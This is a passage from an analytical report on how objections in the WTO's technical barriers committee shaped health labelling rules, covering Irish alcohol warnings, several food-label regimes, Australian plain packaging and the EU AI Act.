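In 2016, Ireland notified the WTO of a public health bill on alcohol. Seven governments commented on its labelling rules in a WTO committee between 2016 and 2019. The United States complained that exporters would need labels specific to Ireland and could no longer move stock freely around Europe. Argentina wanted the warnings to distinguish abusive from responsible drinking, and Mexico suggested awareness campaigns instead. Ireland passed the law in November 2018, before these discussions ended, but left the wording of the warnings to later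 regulations.

Ireland sent the draft regulations to the European Commission in June 2022 under a separate EU procedure for national product rules. Thirteen EU governments opposed them, according to slides by oriGIn (2023), an association of producers whose goods have protected place names. According to the law firm Covington's *Alcohol labelling in Ireland* (2023), nine of those governments filed formal objections that extended the waiting period to December, but the Commission did not block the draft.

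Ireland then notified the WTO on 6 February 2023. Beforehand, a senior official in Ireland's trade ministry told the Department of Health that it would have to show that the labels did not breach WTO rules, and urged it to strengthen its explanatory document. The Irish Times (2023) reported this from emails released under a freedom of information request. The prospect of foreign comments thus put pressure on the Department of Health to make a better case for its rule, so notification could help even if nobody comments.

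Governments had until 7 May to comment, and Ireland's health minister signed the regulations on or shortly before 22 May. Bottles and cans would have to warn that alcohol causes liver disease and that it has a "direct link" with "fatal cancers". They would also have to show a pregnancy warning, the calorie content and the grams of alcohol. The regulations kept the words "direct link" and "fatal", which the industry had objected to in 2022.

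The committee discussed the regulations on 21 June 2023, a month after the minister signed them. The United States, Mexico and the Dominican Republic raised a concern about them, and Japan, Canada, Chile, Argentina, New Zealand, Colombia, Cuba, Australia and Guatemala supported it, according to the WTO's list of concerns for the meeting. The list still described the regulations as a proposed measure.

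The Irish Times' *Ireland's alcohol warning label plan triggers US concern at WTO meeting* (2023) relays a Geneva trade official's account of the meeting. Critics of the plan mainly objected to the cost of labels made only for Ireland and the difficulty of moving stock within the European market. Some stressed the importance of common EU rules, and others said the warnings lacked objective scientific evidence. Speaking for Ireland, the EU answered that importers could add the information on a sticker after the drinks arrived, and that businesses had three years to adapt. It said EU-wide labels were still at an early stage and promised further replies after the meeting.

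Stickers are a good answer to the complaint about special production runs, but they still cost money and did not change the warnings. The committee discussed the labels again in November 2023, and Ireland kept its wording and its start date of 22 May 2026. The objections of twelve governments had produced no visible change to the rules.

### Why the start date moved

In 2025, Ireland postponed its alcohol warning labels. *Frequently Asked Questions on Alcohol Health Labelling*, from the national health service (HSE), confirms that amending regulations delayed the start. The new date is September 2028, and the health minister told parliament that the delay was due to "economic circumstances", according to the legal information service Lexis+.

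The delay dilutes the rule, because drinkers will go without mandatory warnings for more than two extra years. Some bottles in Irish shops already carry the warnings. *Irish consumers influenced to buy less or no alcohol* (McCarthaigh, 2026) reports on a study in which 25 percent of the shoppers who noticed them said the warnings had led them to buy less alcohol, or none, on that trip. People aren't always accurate about why they buy things, and the figure leaves out everyone who didn't notice the label. Even so, the delay probably does some harm to health.

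The timing makes the committee an unlikely main cause. Ireland had withstood years of objections there, and no government had started a formal dispute over the labels. The new factor in 2025 was the tariff conflict between the United States and the EU. That March, President Trump threatened a 200 percent tariff on European wine and spirits, and the United States is the largest market for Irish whiskey. The minister's phrase does not mention tariffs, but it fits them much better than it fits a 2023 committee discussion.

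The domestic industry had been lobbying against the labels for years, so its opposition doesn't explain why the government gave way in 2025 and not earlier. But a government worried about a big export industry is more likely to grant a request that the industry has already made. Fear of tariffs and lobbying at home probably worked together, and either could have had its effect even if the TBT committee had never met.

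The committee may have contributed indirectly. On 22 May 2023, Drinks Ireland, the country's main drinks lobby, said in its press release *Department of Health railroading alcohol labelling legislation* that the government must address concerns from 23 countries. Foreign objections had become an argument in Irish politics, and they may have made the labels look like a trade problem before the tariff threat. This effect can't be measured from the public record, but the Irish government's refusal to change course in 2023 suggests that it was small.

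In November 2026, the campaign group Alcohol Action Ireland accused the industry of trying to derail the labels with a new report, and warned that moving the dispute to Brussels could freeze the delayed law, according to Vinetur's *Alcohol Action Ireland says industry report seeks to derail Irish warning labels* (2026).

### From the company to the health ministry

An exporter's complaint can reach a foreign health ministry in five steps, and the Irish case has evidence for each of them.

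1. Companies agree on their objections, usually through a trade association. Cott, Dunaiceva and colleagues (2025), in *Labelling the debate*, analysed 16 industry submissions to the European Commission about Ireland's 2022 draft. All 16 opposed it. British trade associations and a European wine association used an identical sentence about the lack of evidence, and three other European associations shared a sentence about whether the labels were necessary. Spirits Canada urged Ireland and the EU to put the rules before the TBT committee.

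2. The association takes the objections to its own government. In 2023, Australia's wine producers gave the Australian government their comments on the Irish rules, as their association records in Australian Grape & Wine's *Irish Public Health (Alcohol) (Labelling) Regulations 2022*. The trade ministry then decides whether to act, and may not ask its own health ministry for advice.

3. A delegate presents the objection as the government's position. The delegate may leave out the association's name, and the objection now comes with the weight of a trading partner.

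4. Other exporting countries join in at the committee. Twelve governments objecting to Ireland's labels look like twelve separate judgments, even if several of them are relying on the same industry briefing.

5. The objection goes to the regulating country's trade officials, who pass it to the health ministry. That ministry has to spend time on an answer and may begin to worry about a dispute. Local companies can meanwhile cite the foreign objections as independent support for their own view.

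The submissions that Cott and colleagues studied are better evidence of industry influence than a general list of industry arguments, because they concern the same rule and came months before the June 2023 meeting. Eleven called the labels a trade barrier, nine objected to the cost of relabelling, and 14 disputed the labels' scientific basis. The delegates made all three points. But governments had been making some of them since the first round of discussions, so they didn't need to learn those from the 2022 submissions. The industry was also active in that first round. The Distilled Spirits Council of the United States made a submission in September 2016 in response to Ireland's first WTO notification, according to its later letter to the Commission, *Ireland Public Health (Alcohol) (Labeling) Regulations 2022* (2022).

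Companies can complete all five steps without capturing the rule, as in 2023, when Ireland's Department of Health heard the objections and kept its warnings. The steps might still deter or delay governments that have not yet drafted a rule, an effect called regulatory chill. South African health officials interviewed for *Do international trade and investment agreements generate regulatory chill* denied that objections to other countries' food labels had delayed their own, but they were studying those cases and proceeding cautiously.

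### Who is absent from the room

In general, only governments take part in the committee's meetings, with some intergovernmental organisations as observers. Drinks companies, cancer charities and patient groups can't attend, but trade ministries have a reason to speak for the companies. An Australian cancer charity might welcome warnings on Irish bottles, but Australia's trade ministry has little to gain by making the charity's case.

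The ministry that wrote a rule may be only indirectly involved in discussing it with other governments. Irish officials attend the meetings, but the European Commission speaks for all EU members on trade, as the responsible minister told the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, in December 2023. The Department of Health was responsible for the labels, but Ireland's position reached the Commission through its representatives in Geneva.

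The World Health Organization (WHO) can attend the committee's meetings as an observer through the food standards body it runs jointly with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. After delegates questioned the science at the June 2023 meeting, the WHO told them that alcohol causes several cancers, including those of the mouth, larynx and liver, and that no level of drinking is safe. The committee therefore heard a public-health view from a body with more authority on cancer than any trade delegate. Barlow and colleagues had recommended that the WHO be more involved in alcohol discussions and that public-health groups get timely chances to comment on their governments' positions.

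In the United States, such groups had to write from outside the process. The Consumer Federation of America (2023) and other consumer and health organisations asked the Commerce Secretary in a June 2023 letter not to oppose Ireland's labels. The United States raised its concern that same month. The WTO's list for the meeting has columns for the members that raised each concern and those that supported it, but none for governments that favour the rule.

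## Food labels and plain tobacco packs: drafts that changed and drafts that held

Ireland kept the wording of its alcohol warnings through years of objections, but other governments conceded far more when they faced similar objections in the same committee. Food labels allow a close comparison because Thailand, Chile, Indonesia, Peru and Ecuador all proposed compulsory warnings or ratings for the front of food packs and met nearly the same complaints. Thow, Hawkes and colleagues (2017) coded the minutes for all five countries in *Nutrition Labelling is a Trade Policy Issue*. Each time, delegates accepted that preventing diet-related disease was a legitimate aim, but they asked for proof that the label would work, suggested voluntary labels or education campaigns instead, and said the draft departed from international standards.

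### Thailand drops its traffic lights

In 2006, Thailand notified a draft rule for five groups of snacks that children often eat. The committee discussed it at five meetings, and Thailand postponed the rule in 2008. A different rule took effect in August 2012.

| | Draft of 2006 | Rule in force from 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | "Children should take less" | Eat a small amount and exercise | Diluted |
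| Nutrition panel | Traffic-light colours | Percentages of the recommended daily intake, without colours | Probably diluted |
| Foods covered | Five groups of snacks | Five groups of snacks | Same at first, extended later |
| Start | Postponed in 2008 | August 2012 | Delayed |

Suppose a bag of crisps contains 18 grams of fat. The adopted label gives that figure and a percentage, about 28 if the recommended daily amount is 65 grams. The traffic light label would have shown the fat level as a colour, with red for high, which a child can understand without knowing what a daily intake is. *Food and nutrition labelling in Thailand* (Rimpeekool, Seubsman and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2007 test in which 450 Thai participants found the traffic light the easiest of several designs to understand. A 2009 study by Thailand's food regulator favoured daily amounts, but research in other countries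 generally supports simple, coloured labels.

Foreign pressure is the usual explanation for the switch. Barlow, Labonte and colleagues (2018), in *Trade challenges at the World Trade Organization to national noncommunicable disease prevention*, cite the switch as a well-known case of a government backing down after the United States argued that its label broke WTO rules. Canada's delegate also passed on a complaint from Canadian manufacturers, who questioned the draft's scientific merit and said it discriminated against snacks.

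Thai support for the traffic-light label continued after the postponement. The cabinet and a national health assembly backed it in 2010, and eight Thai health organisations and many parents petitioned the prime minister for it in 2011. The Federation of Thai Industries argued that people might eat too much food with a green label. The regulator chose a label showing daily amounts that year. Foreign objections probably helped to cause the delay, and Thai manufacturers then won the domestic debate.

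Thailand has since extended the weaker label to more foods, including roasted nuts and seeds (Australian Department of Agriculture, 2023). The latest version took effect in July 2024, and the WTO's *Ministry of Public Health (MOPH) Notification No. 446* (2024) still carries the number of the 2006 draft. The original question is still open. Two decades after the first draft, *Consumer understanding, preferences and acceptance of front-of-pack labels in Thailand* again compared daily amounts with traffic lights and warnings.

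### Chile shrinks its stop sign

Chile's Congress passed a food labelling law in 2012, after five years of debate, and left the details to the health ministry. The ministry's first draft reached the WTO in January 2013. Eleven members raised concerns about it, and a WTO committee discussed the law at every meeting until November 2016. *Nutritional Regulation and International Trade in APEC Economies*, by Boza, Polanco and Espinoza, traces these exchanges, and a 2018 study by Barlow and colleagues records how the warning sign on the label changed.

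| | Draft of 2013 | Rule in force from 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | Stop sign, red or black | Black octagon with the words "High in" and the nutrient | About the same |
| Size | At least 20% of the front of the pack | 4–7% of the pack's surface | Diluted |
| Start | 2013 | June 2016 | Delayed by three years |

The ministry also introduced the limits in stages. Solid food needed a warning if it contained more than 22.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams from 2016, 15 grams from 2018 and 10 grams from 2019. A biscuit with 12 grams per 100 grams therefore needed no warning for the first three years. Small firms did not have to label anything until 2019. Foreign producers, however, could put the warnings on stickers, which delegates had repeatedly asked about. This saved exporters money without changing what shoppers read.

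Chile told other members that their comments and those of its own food industry had influenced the changes. At one point it considered letting producers choose from several warning colours, including green. A green warning would have been close to useless, because a food industry group was already promoting green as the mark of a healthy choice. The final rule allowed only black.

The ministry gave way on size and timing but kept a design that it had tested. In 2012, before notifying the WTO, it commissioned a University of Chile study, which found that the chosen label affected purchases more than the alternatives did. The smaller octagons seem to have had some effect, though nobody tested whether the larger sign would have had more. In a December 2016 survey of 1,067 people in and around Santiago, 44 percent said they compared the number of warnings on different products, and more than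 nine in ten of those said this influenced what they bought. The ministry also reported that manufacturers were changing their recipes.

### Peru, Ecuador and Indonesia

Peru's Congress also passed its law before the argument in Geneva ended. Mexico suggested "daily meal guides" instead of warnings, and the United States reported that its packaged-food industry worried about the cost. Peru kept the warnings but postponed them from December 2017 to June 2019, partly so that Congress could debate them further. Ecuador, which chose traffic-light labels like Thailand's, faced questions at four meetings and introduced the labels in 2014.

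Indonesia backed down over its food labels. In 2013, its health ministry decreed that processed foods must carry health messages and state their sugar, salt and fat content from April 2016. Dorlach and Mertenskötter (2020) found that the government notified the WTO because multinational food companies demanded it. The companies then used the notification to bring the EU into their dispute with the ministry, sending their objections to EU trade officials and asking them to raise the matter at the next committee meeting. Indonesia later told the committee that it had postponed the labels until 2019 and would consider a public education campaign instead, as an EU delegate had suggested.

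### Ninety-three challenged rules

Cases like these attract researchers because something happened in them. Barlow and colleagues built their 2018 dataset to find out how often governments challenge health rules, using the committee's records for 1995 to 2016, covering 122 WTO members. They started with rules that governments had registered as protecting human health or safety. If another member had raised a rule, they read the minutes and coded the product, the type of rule, the arguments against it and whether it was already in force. They kept only rules on food, drink and tobacco, which left 93.

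Labels were the most common target, with 39 of the 93 challenges. In 57 cases the rule was still a draft, so the government could easily have changed it. Forty-four challenges came up at three or more meetings. Only one of the 93 led to a formal dispute. The researchers use "challenge" for mild exchanges as well as accusations. In 14 cases, for instance, members wanted clarification, such as which products the rule covered.

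The study's published numbers don't support its best-known finding, that high-income countries raised 77 percent of the challenges against low- and lower-middle-income countries. The 77 percent is 72 out of 93, but the study counts only 37 challenges against those two groups, and only 42 by the highest-income members against anyone. Those members raised 45 percent of all challenges and faced 44 percent, which looks balanced. There is still some sign of imbalance in the pairs of countries with the most challenges between them. The EU challenged Brazil eight times, and Canada, the EU and the United States each challenged Ecuador five times.

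Besides the rules in Chile and Indonesia, the researchers describe two others that changed or started late after a challenge, in Colombia and Saudi Arabia. Colombia drafted health warnings for alcohol in 2009. The EU and the United States objected at five meetings, and the final rule contained no health warnings. Saudi Arabia introduced its warning on energy drinks in 2017, after an official told the committee that the start had been "delayed more than once in response to the concerns of WTO Members". The Saudi case is unusually good evidence that objections caused a delay, because the government itself gave them as the reason.

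Barlow and colleagues picked these four cases because a rich country had objected and the rule had changed, so four out of 93 is not a success rate for objections. They left out Thailand because others had already described it in detail. They could not trace what happened in most of the other cases, so the true number of successful objections could be five or fifty.

### Why Australia's plain packs survived

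Australia's law on tobacco packaging was the only rule that led to a formal dispute. Since December 2012, cigarettes in Australia have come in packs of a single drab colour, with large graphic warnings and the brand name in standard lettering. Logos and brand colours are illegal. Tobacco companies and tobacco-exporting countries feared that other governments would copy the law, and they challenged it in several places at once.

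Australia's highest court rejected the companies' constitutional case in 2012. Philip Morris Asia, part of one of the largest tobacco companies, also sued under an investment treaty. Such treaties often let a foreign company claim compensation directly from a government before a private tribunal. The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2015 because it had no jurisdiction, so it never ruled on plain packaging. Only governments can bring cases at the WTO, and five developing countries did so after lobbying by tobacco companies. A WTO panel ruled for Australia in 2018, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in 2020, more than eight years after the law passed.

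The panel's approach made the law easier to defend. The panel asked whether the evidence as a whole gave a reasonable basis for believing that plain packs make tobacco less appealing. As Boza and colleagues explain, it declined to settle scientific debates or judge the merits of every study. The complaining countries had to show that the law restricted trade more than necessary. The panel also left governments some room to experiment, since nobody could measure the effect of plain packs until a country had introduced them.

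Australia also had the support of a treaty, the WHO-sponsored Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which requires governments to adopt effective packaging and labelling measures and to restrict tobacco promotion. Barlow, Labonte and colleagues (2019) found in *WHO response to WTO member state challenges* that WHO representatives cited this treaty in the TBT committee when New Zealand, France, Norway and Singapore proposed plain packs. The researchers found no sign that the WHO had spoken in support of any of the challenged food and drink rules between 1995 and 2016. The WHO has no similar treaty on diet to cite.

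The tobacco rules also had weaker opponents. Most challenges came from low- and middle-income countries with large tobacco industries, and their targets were mainly rich countries. Honduras could sue Australia, but it could not hurt Australian exports much. Thailand and Indonesia, by contrast, faced objections from some of the world's largest markets.

The defence was still expensive. Barlow and colleagues cite a report that Australia spent more than US$50 million on the WTO and investment cases. The investment tribunal later ordered Philip Morris to pay part of Australia's legal costs, but the government could not count on that during the case. The prospect of such a bill could be enough to make a country with a small health budget drop a rule.

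### South Africa waits for the rulings

South Africa's health ministry wanted plain packs too. For *Do international trade and investment agreements generate regulatory chill in public health*, Milsom, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 officials, academics, campaigners and company representatives in 2019 and early 2020. Trade officials told them that South Africa had delayed plain packs for about two years until it knew how Australia's cases would end. One official said the government did not want to introduce the packs and then have to withdraw them.

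The study distinguishes three kinds of regulatory chill, which the heater example can illustrate:

- **Anticipatory chill** occurs while officials are still developing policy. They take possible disputes into account in advance, across many areas, and this slows or weakens their rules. An example would be Norland notifying 60 seconds instead of 30.
- **Response chill** affects a particular rule after a government learns of a possible dispute over it, including a dispute against another country. If Estmark sued a third country over the same switch, Norland might pause its own draft until the case was over.
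- **Precedential chill** follows the end of a dispute. If the third country lost, Norland might abandon its switch for fear of losing as well.

South Africa's wait was response chill. The evidence is officials' recollections, but they were describing their own government's decision and had no obvious reason to invent the delay. Australia's victories then made South Africa more confident about going ahead. A defeat might have discouraged many countries at once, which is presumably one reason the tobacco companies fought so hard over one fairly small market.

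The researchers also found anticipatory chill in food and alcohol policy. Officials collected local evidence, checked international standards and looked for the version of a rule that would restrict trade least. Some of this work probably improved the rules, but it was slow because the health ministry had little money for research. South Africa drafted a front-of-pack food label in 2014 and was still working on it when the study appeared in 2021. One health official admitted that gathering evidence was delaying the label, but said the ministry needed the evidence in case of a trade dispute.

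Trade arguments did not always work. South Africa adopted strict limits on the marketing of infant formula, although companies complained that parts of the draft went further than international standards. It also introduced a tax on sugary drinks after a sugar-producing European country urged it not to. The tax was 11 percent instead of the planned 20, but the interviews don't establish who was responsible for the cut.

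The sample may understate political pressure. The researchers found senior political figures very hard to recruit, and some health officials suspected that politicians had the most important conversations with each other in private.

### Trade agreements with the United States and the EU

If trade pressure often stops health rules, countries under more pressure should have fewer such rules. Barlow and Allen tested this in *US and EU Free Trade Agreements and implementation of policies* (2023), using data on 127 countries in 2014, 2016 and 2019. They looked at ten policies that the WHO recommends, such as tobacco taxes, graphic warnings on cigarettes and limits on marketing unhealthy food to children. They matched countries that had a trade agreement with the United States or the EU to countries that had none but were similar in income, democracy, region and other characteristics.

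Averaged over all ten policies, countries with a US or EU agreement were about five percentage points less likely to have a policy at least partly in place, but neither the US nor the EU average was statistically significant. The gaps for some policies were much larger. Countries with a US agreement were 37 points less likely to have fully introduced graphic tobacco warnings, and those with an EU agreement were 28 points less likely. Countries with an EU agreement were also 25 points less likely to restrict food marketing to children.

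Nine of the 48 tests found significantly fewer policies in countries with agreements, and one found significantly more. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 48 tests, so it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. But the tests overlap, because the researchers often counted the same policy twice, once as partly introduced and once as fully introduced.

The largest gap raises doubts about the cause. Countries with a US agreement were 53 percentage points less likely to have even partial bans on smoking in public places. These bans govern where people smoke and treat imported and local cigarettes alike, so companies have little basis in trade law for challenging them. Perhaps tobacco companies lobby harder against every kind of rule once an agreement opens a market to them. Or the countries that sign US agreements may already differ in their attitude to tobacco.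 Barlow and Allen found no similar gap for two health policies that companies had no reason to oppose. This is evidence against a general weakness in health policy, but not against a difference specific to tobacco. They could not compare the same countries before and after signing.

The study provides little evidence about comment processes themselves. The researchers compared only countries with the same WTO status, and all the countries with US agreements were WTO members, so both groups already had to notify drafts and take foreign comments. Any effect must come from what the agreements add, such as companies' right to sue governments, formal channels for companies to influence rules, and access to a large market that a partner can threaten to withdraw. This is some reason to keep a comment process separate from such powers.

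### What helped governments hold

Money helped Australia, but Chile, Peru and Ecuador kept their labels without paying for litigation because nobody brought a case against them. A government that refuses to back down probably faces a higher risk of a dispute than the one in 93 in the 2018 dataset, since some governments avoided disputes by backing down. Still, a ministry that drops a rule at the first objection is probably overestimating the risk.

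A government's dependence on a particular market may matter more than its legal budget. According to Milsom and colleagues, the United States threatened in 2015 to end special access for about 6,000 South African products unless South Africa removed barriers to American chicken. South Africa could not have removed that threat with evidence about chicken. It agreed, and relaxed some of its food safety standards for poultry.

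Trade lawyers can tell a ministry which objections it can safely reject. Boza and colleagues noted in 2019 that the WTO had never issued a final ruling that a government had broken Article 2.2, the rule against restricting trade more than necessary. Delegates cited this article against all five food labels. A health ministry without its own trade lawyers might think such an objection means it would probably lose a dispute. Dorlach and Mertenskötter argue that multinational companies often overpower health regulators in this way, using interpretations of trade law that favor the companies.

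Chile's research helped because it was ready before the objections arrived and covered the exact choice that critics challenged. Thailand tested label designs only after its draft had drawn objections. Evidence was not enough on its own, though, since the traffic-light label did well in the Thai test and still was not chosen. Thow and colleagues advise governments to define a label's aim narrowly, for example as giving shoppers information they can understand. Showing that a label does this is much easier than showing that it reduces obesity, and a narrow aim leaves critics fewer alternatives to propose.

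A rule is easier to defend when it is based on an international standard or treaty that other governments recognize. Codex, the UN food standards body, had no specific guidance on front-of-pack warnings when the five countries proposed theirs. When Thailand based a 2016 draft on infant formula on a WHO code, the United States replied that the code was voluntary and did not meet the committee's criteria for an international standard. The tobacco treaty was harder to dismiss because it binds the governments that joined it.

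The cases also differ in their legal basis, which has received less attention. Chile, Peru, Ireland and Australia all had an act of parliament behind their rules. Thailand and Indonesia relied on ministry rules, which a minister can postpone without anyone else's approval. Ecuador managed without a statute, so one isn't essential, and these few cases can't settle how much a statute matters. The drawback of a statute is that if parliament decides on a warning before other countries see it, even a very good comment comes too late to change the basic choice.

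### Objections with merit

Some critics were right about the drafts. Chile set its limits per 100 grams, so butter and salad dressing need warnings even though people eat them in small amounts. The United States and Canada asked for limits based on normal servings. Chile answered that Codex also uses 100 grams, but Codex does so for claims such as "low fat", which serve a different purpose from warnings. Chile's choice is defensible because a manufacturer could escape a per-serving limit by declaring a smaller serving, but it does involve the trade-off the critics identified.

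The EU objected that no scientific evidence showed at what level sugar or salt becomes dangerous. Chile had instead based its limits for solid food on the nutrient content of natural foods, and its limits for drinks on cow's milk. Any limit would have been somewhat arbitrary, so the objection was a weak reason to have none. Chile's evidence was also mostly about what people buy, and Boza and colleagues, writing three years after the labels appeared, considered the link to obesity unproven.

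Delegates often suggested alternatives that were worse than the drafts. In their 2019 article, Barlow and colleagues cite extensive evidence that meal guides and education campaigns do little or nothing to prevent obesity. Even a delegate who correctly identifies a flaw in a draft can propose a remedy that would protect people less.

A government can also respond to a fair objection in the wrong way. South Africa planned to make its alcohol warnings cover one-eighth of the container, and local producers said this area was hard to calculate on a bottle. A table of sizes in centimetres would have solved the problem. In October 2020, the health ministry instead repealed all the planned changes, including the larger warnings, and said it would review them.

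One comment on Chile's law would have made it stricter. Brazil pointed out that the law did not cover fast-food meals, which are often high in fat, sugar and salt. Brazil was probably trying to show that the law was inconsistent, but Chile's health ministry agreed that it should also cover prepared and unpackaged food. That includes most bread in Chile, which alone supplied about three-quarters of the recommended maximum salt intake. By 2019 the ministry had not extended the law.

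## The EU AI Act before the WTO committee

The EU's AI Act met much less resistance in the TBT committee than food and alcohol labels did. The WTO's *16-18 November 2022 TBT Committee Meeting Annotated Draft Agenda* (2022) lists China as the only member questioning the AI Act. The same agenda lists thirteen governments questioning an EU draft on residues of two pesticides. At one meeting in June 2023, twelve governments questioned Ireland's alcohol labels.

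At least one other government, the United States, raised objections outside the committee. The Act is still a useful case because the EU notified it as a draft, a foreign government asked for specific changes, and both the draft and the final text are public.

### A draft already on the move

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by how risky their use was. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and applied most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. These included AI that controls the safety of lifts or medical devices, and AI used in areas such as hiring and policing. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for instance, would have to check its training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and assess the system against the rules before selling it.

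The EU notified the draft to the WTO on 11 November 2021, almost seven months after the Commission proposed it, under the number G/TBT/N/EU/850. *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee* (Locks, 2023), a set of slides by a legal counsellor at the WTO secretariat, quotes the EU's assurance that the draft contained only "the minimum necessary requirements" to protect safety and fundamental rights. The assurance addresses in advance the usual complaint that a rule restricts trade more than necessary. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act is a technical regulation, but the EU avoided an argument about secrecy by notifying it.

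Published accounts of the case contain little evidence that other governments sent written comments on EU/850. Canada raised the draft outside the WTO on 8 March 2022, in a committee set up under its trade agreement with the EU, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Meeting of the CETA Committee on Trade in Goods meeting* (2022). Canada pointed out that many small firms have no staff who deal with regulation. It also wanted Canadian laboratories to be able to test AI products against EU rules, and European laboratories to test against Canadian ones. The EU agreed about small firms, said it was open to exploring the laboratory proposal, and offered another meeting.

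Neither request would have made the Act stricter. The draft already allowed the EU to accept foreign laboratories under an agreement with the other country, so accepting them required no amendment. The final Act does treat small firms more gently, capping their fines at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while larger firms face the higher of the two. But Europe's own small firms wanted relief too, so Canada's comment may have made no difference.

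At the same meeting, Canada asked how the EU deals with foreign concerns once a draft has gone to its legislators. The question was about a renewable energy law, but the answer also applies to the AI Act. The Commission said it took note of all stakeholders' comments, and that the next important step was for the two legislators to agree on their positions. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each decide on their own amendments to the Commission's draft and then negotiate a common text. The Commission takes part in the negotiations and answers for the EU at the WTO, but it can't rewrite the draft on its own. Even if a foreign government persuades the Commission's trade officials, the legislators still have to be persuaded too.

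### China's requests and the EU's answers

China raised the Act as specific trade concern number 736 in March 2022. Da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, describes two main requests:

- China considered the definition of "AI systems" too broad and asked the EU to narrow it. The EU replied that the definition was as technology-neutral as possible, so that it would still work as the technology changed, and that it drew on the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.
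- China asked the EU to delete a rule that gave market surveillance authorities, the national inspectors of products on sale, access to an AI system's source code. Source code is the program as its developers write it, and companies usually treat it as a trade secret. The EU replied that inspectors would have to give reasons for each request and needed the access to check high-risk systems. It considered this a fair balance between safety and intellectual property, and consistent with its international commitments.

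The EU thus defended its draft on both points and offered no amendment. The committee had discussed the concern twice by November 2022, when China brought it up again. At that meeting and during 2023, China also questioned the draft's conformity assessment procedures and asked whether its fines were proportionate. On conformity assessment, the EU referred to the procedures in its existing product laws. The maker of an AI-controlled lift, for example, would have the AI checked as part of the usual assessment for lifts. On fines, the EU said it had modelled them on laws such as its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

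China had a reasonable point about the fines, whatever its motives. The answer was accurate about their structure but not their size. The GDPR's highest fine is 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whereas the draft AI Act's was 6 percent.

Those motives may have had little to do with AI. China raised ten of the 24 new concerns on the November 2022 agenda, on subjects including American ceiling fans and the labelling of squid in Barcelona, so it seems to have been routinely questioning its trading partners' rules. The EU and Japan were also questioning China's rules. Their concern about its rules for information security products, including encryption, had already come up 35 times.

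### The draft and the final Act

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August, as Smuha records in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. On the points that China raised, the text changed as follows:

| | Draft of 2021 | Act of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Software built with any technique on a list, which included statistical methods | Machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs | Mostly clarified, but diluted for some simple software |
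| Inspectors' access to source code | On a reasoned request, if necessary to check a high-risk system | Also requires that documents and tests have proved insufficient | Slightly diluted |
| Highest fine for a banned use | 6% of turnover | 7% of turnover | Strengthened |
| Highest fine for most other breaches | 4% of turnover | 3% of turnover | Diluted |

The rules on who carries out conformity assessments hardly changed. Manufacturers still check most high-risk systems themselves, except those in products that already need an outside assessor and some that identify people by their faces or other physical traits.

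The new definition matters most for simple software. Suppose a welfare office uses a program that scores applicants with a formula written by officials and rejects anyone who scores below 50. The draft might well have covered this program, because its list included expert systems and statistical methods. The final Act's preamble says that the definition should not cover systems that only follow rules set by people. If the formula is unfair, the applicants lose protections that the draft might have given them. The change makes no difference to advanced AI, since a large language model counts as an AI system under either text. The final definition is broader in one respect. It doesn't list techniques, so it covers new ones automatically, whereas the Commission would have had to add them to the draft's list.

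The source code rule changed less than China wanted. Suppose an inspector suspects that a hiring program ranks women too low. Under the draft, the inspector could have asked for the code if the check required it. Under the final Act, the inspector must first study the developer's documents and data and test the program, for example by submitting the same application under a man's name and a woman's. The inspector can demand the code only if this doesn't settle the question. Most inspectors would probably start with such tests anyway, so the loss of protection is small. However, a developer could use the extra condition to delay an investigation.

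China's request also failed completely for the most capable models. The final Act lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate whether the developer is complying or whether the model poses serious risks. The 2021 draft did not include this power because it had no rules for these models.

Some maximum fines rose and others fell. For a company with a worldwide turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum for a banned use rose from 600 million to 700 million euros, while the maximum for failing to keep logs fell from 400 million to 300 million. The maximum for poor training data fell from 600 million to 300 million because the draft had put this breach in the same class as banned uses.

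### Whether China's comments caused the changes

For the definition, the dates nearly rule it out.

| Date | Definition of an AI system | Access to source code |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes a broad list of techniques | Commission proposes access where necessary |
| 11 November 2021 | EU notifies the draft | EU notifies the draft |
| 29 November 2021 | Council presidency proposes a narrower definition | |
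| March 2022 | China asks for a narrower definition | China asks the EU to delete the rule |
| December 2022 | Council adopts a narrower definition | Council makes access a last resort |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts wording close to the OECD's | Parliament prefers access to the trained model |
| November 2023 | OECD revises its own definition | |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on nearly the OECD's new wording | Negotiators keep the Council's conditions for inspectors |

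Slovenia, which was chairing the Council's work, proposed the narrower definition more than three months before China spoke in the committee. It wanted to keep traditional software out of the law. China could in theory have sent a written comment in the 18 days after the notification, but Slovenia would have had to accept it and redraft the text within that time. The change more likely came from the public consultation on the draft, which closed in August 2021 and in which technology companies complained that the definition was too broad. The final wording follows the OECD's, and China is not an OECD member.

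China's influence is more plausible for source code, since the Council adopted the stricter conditions nine months after China first objected. But technology companies had also objected to the rule, and member states had their own firms' trade secrets to protect. In trade treaties with Japan and the United Kingdom, the EU had also agreed not to demand source code, with some exceptions. A Council paper that cited the WTO discussion would be good evidence of Chinese influence, but the published accounts of the exchange don't mention one. At most, China probably had a small influence on a change that the Council had enough other reasons to make.

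The Act also changed in ways that China is not reported to have requested. Sekine notes in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* that the draft required the data for high-risk systems to be complete and free of errors, which critics considered too heavy a burden. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". No large dataset is free of errors, so the change is mostly a clarification, though it also gives careless developers an excuse. If legislators made changes like this without prompting from China, a change that matches a Chinese request is weak evidence that the request caused it.

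If any government commented in writing on EU/850, the Act could still appear in Lam's statistics as a draft that changed after a foreign comment.

### How deep the discussion went

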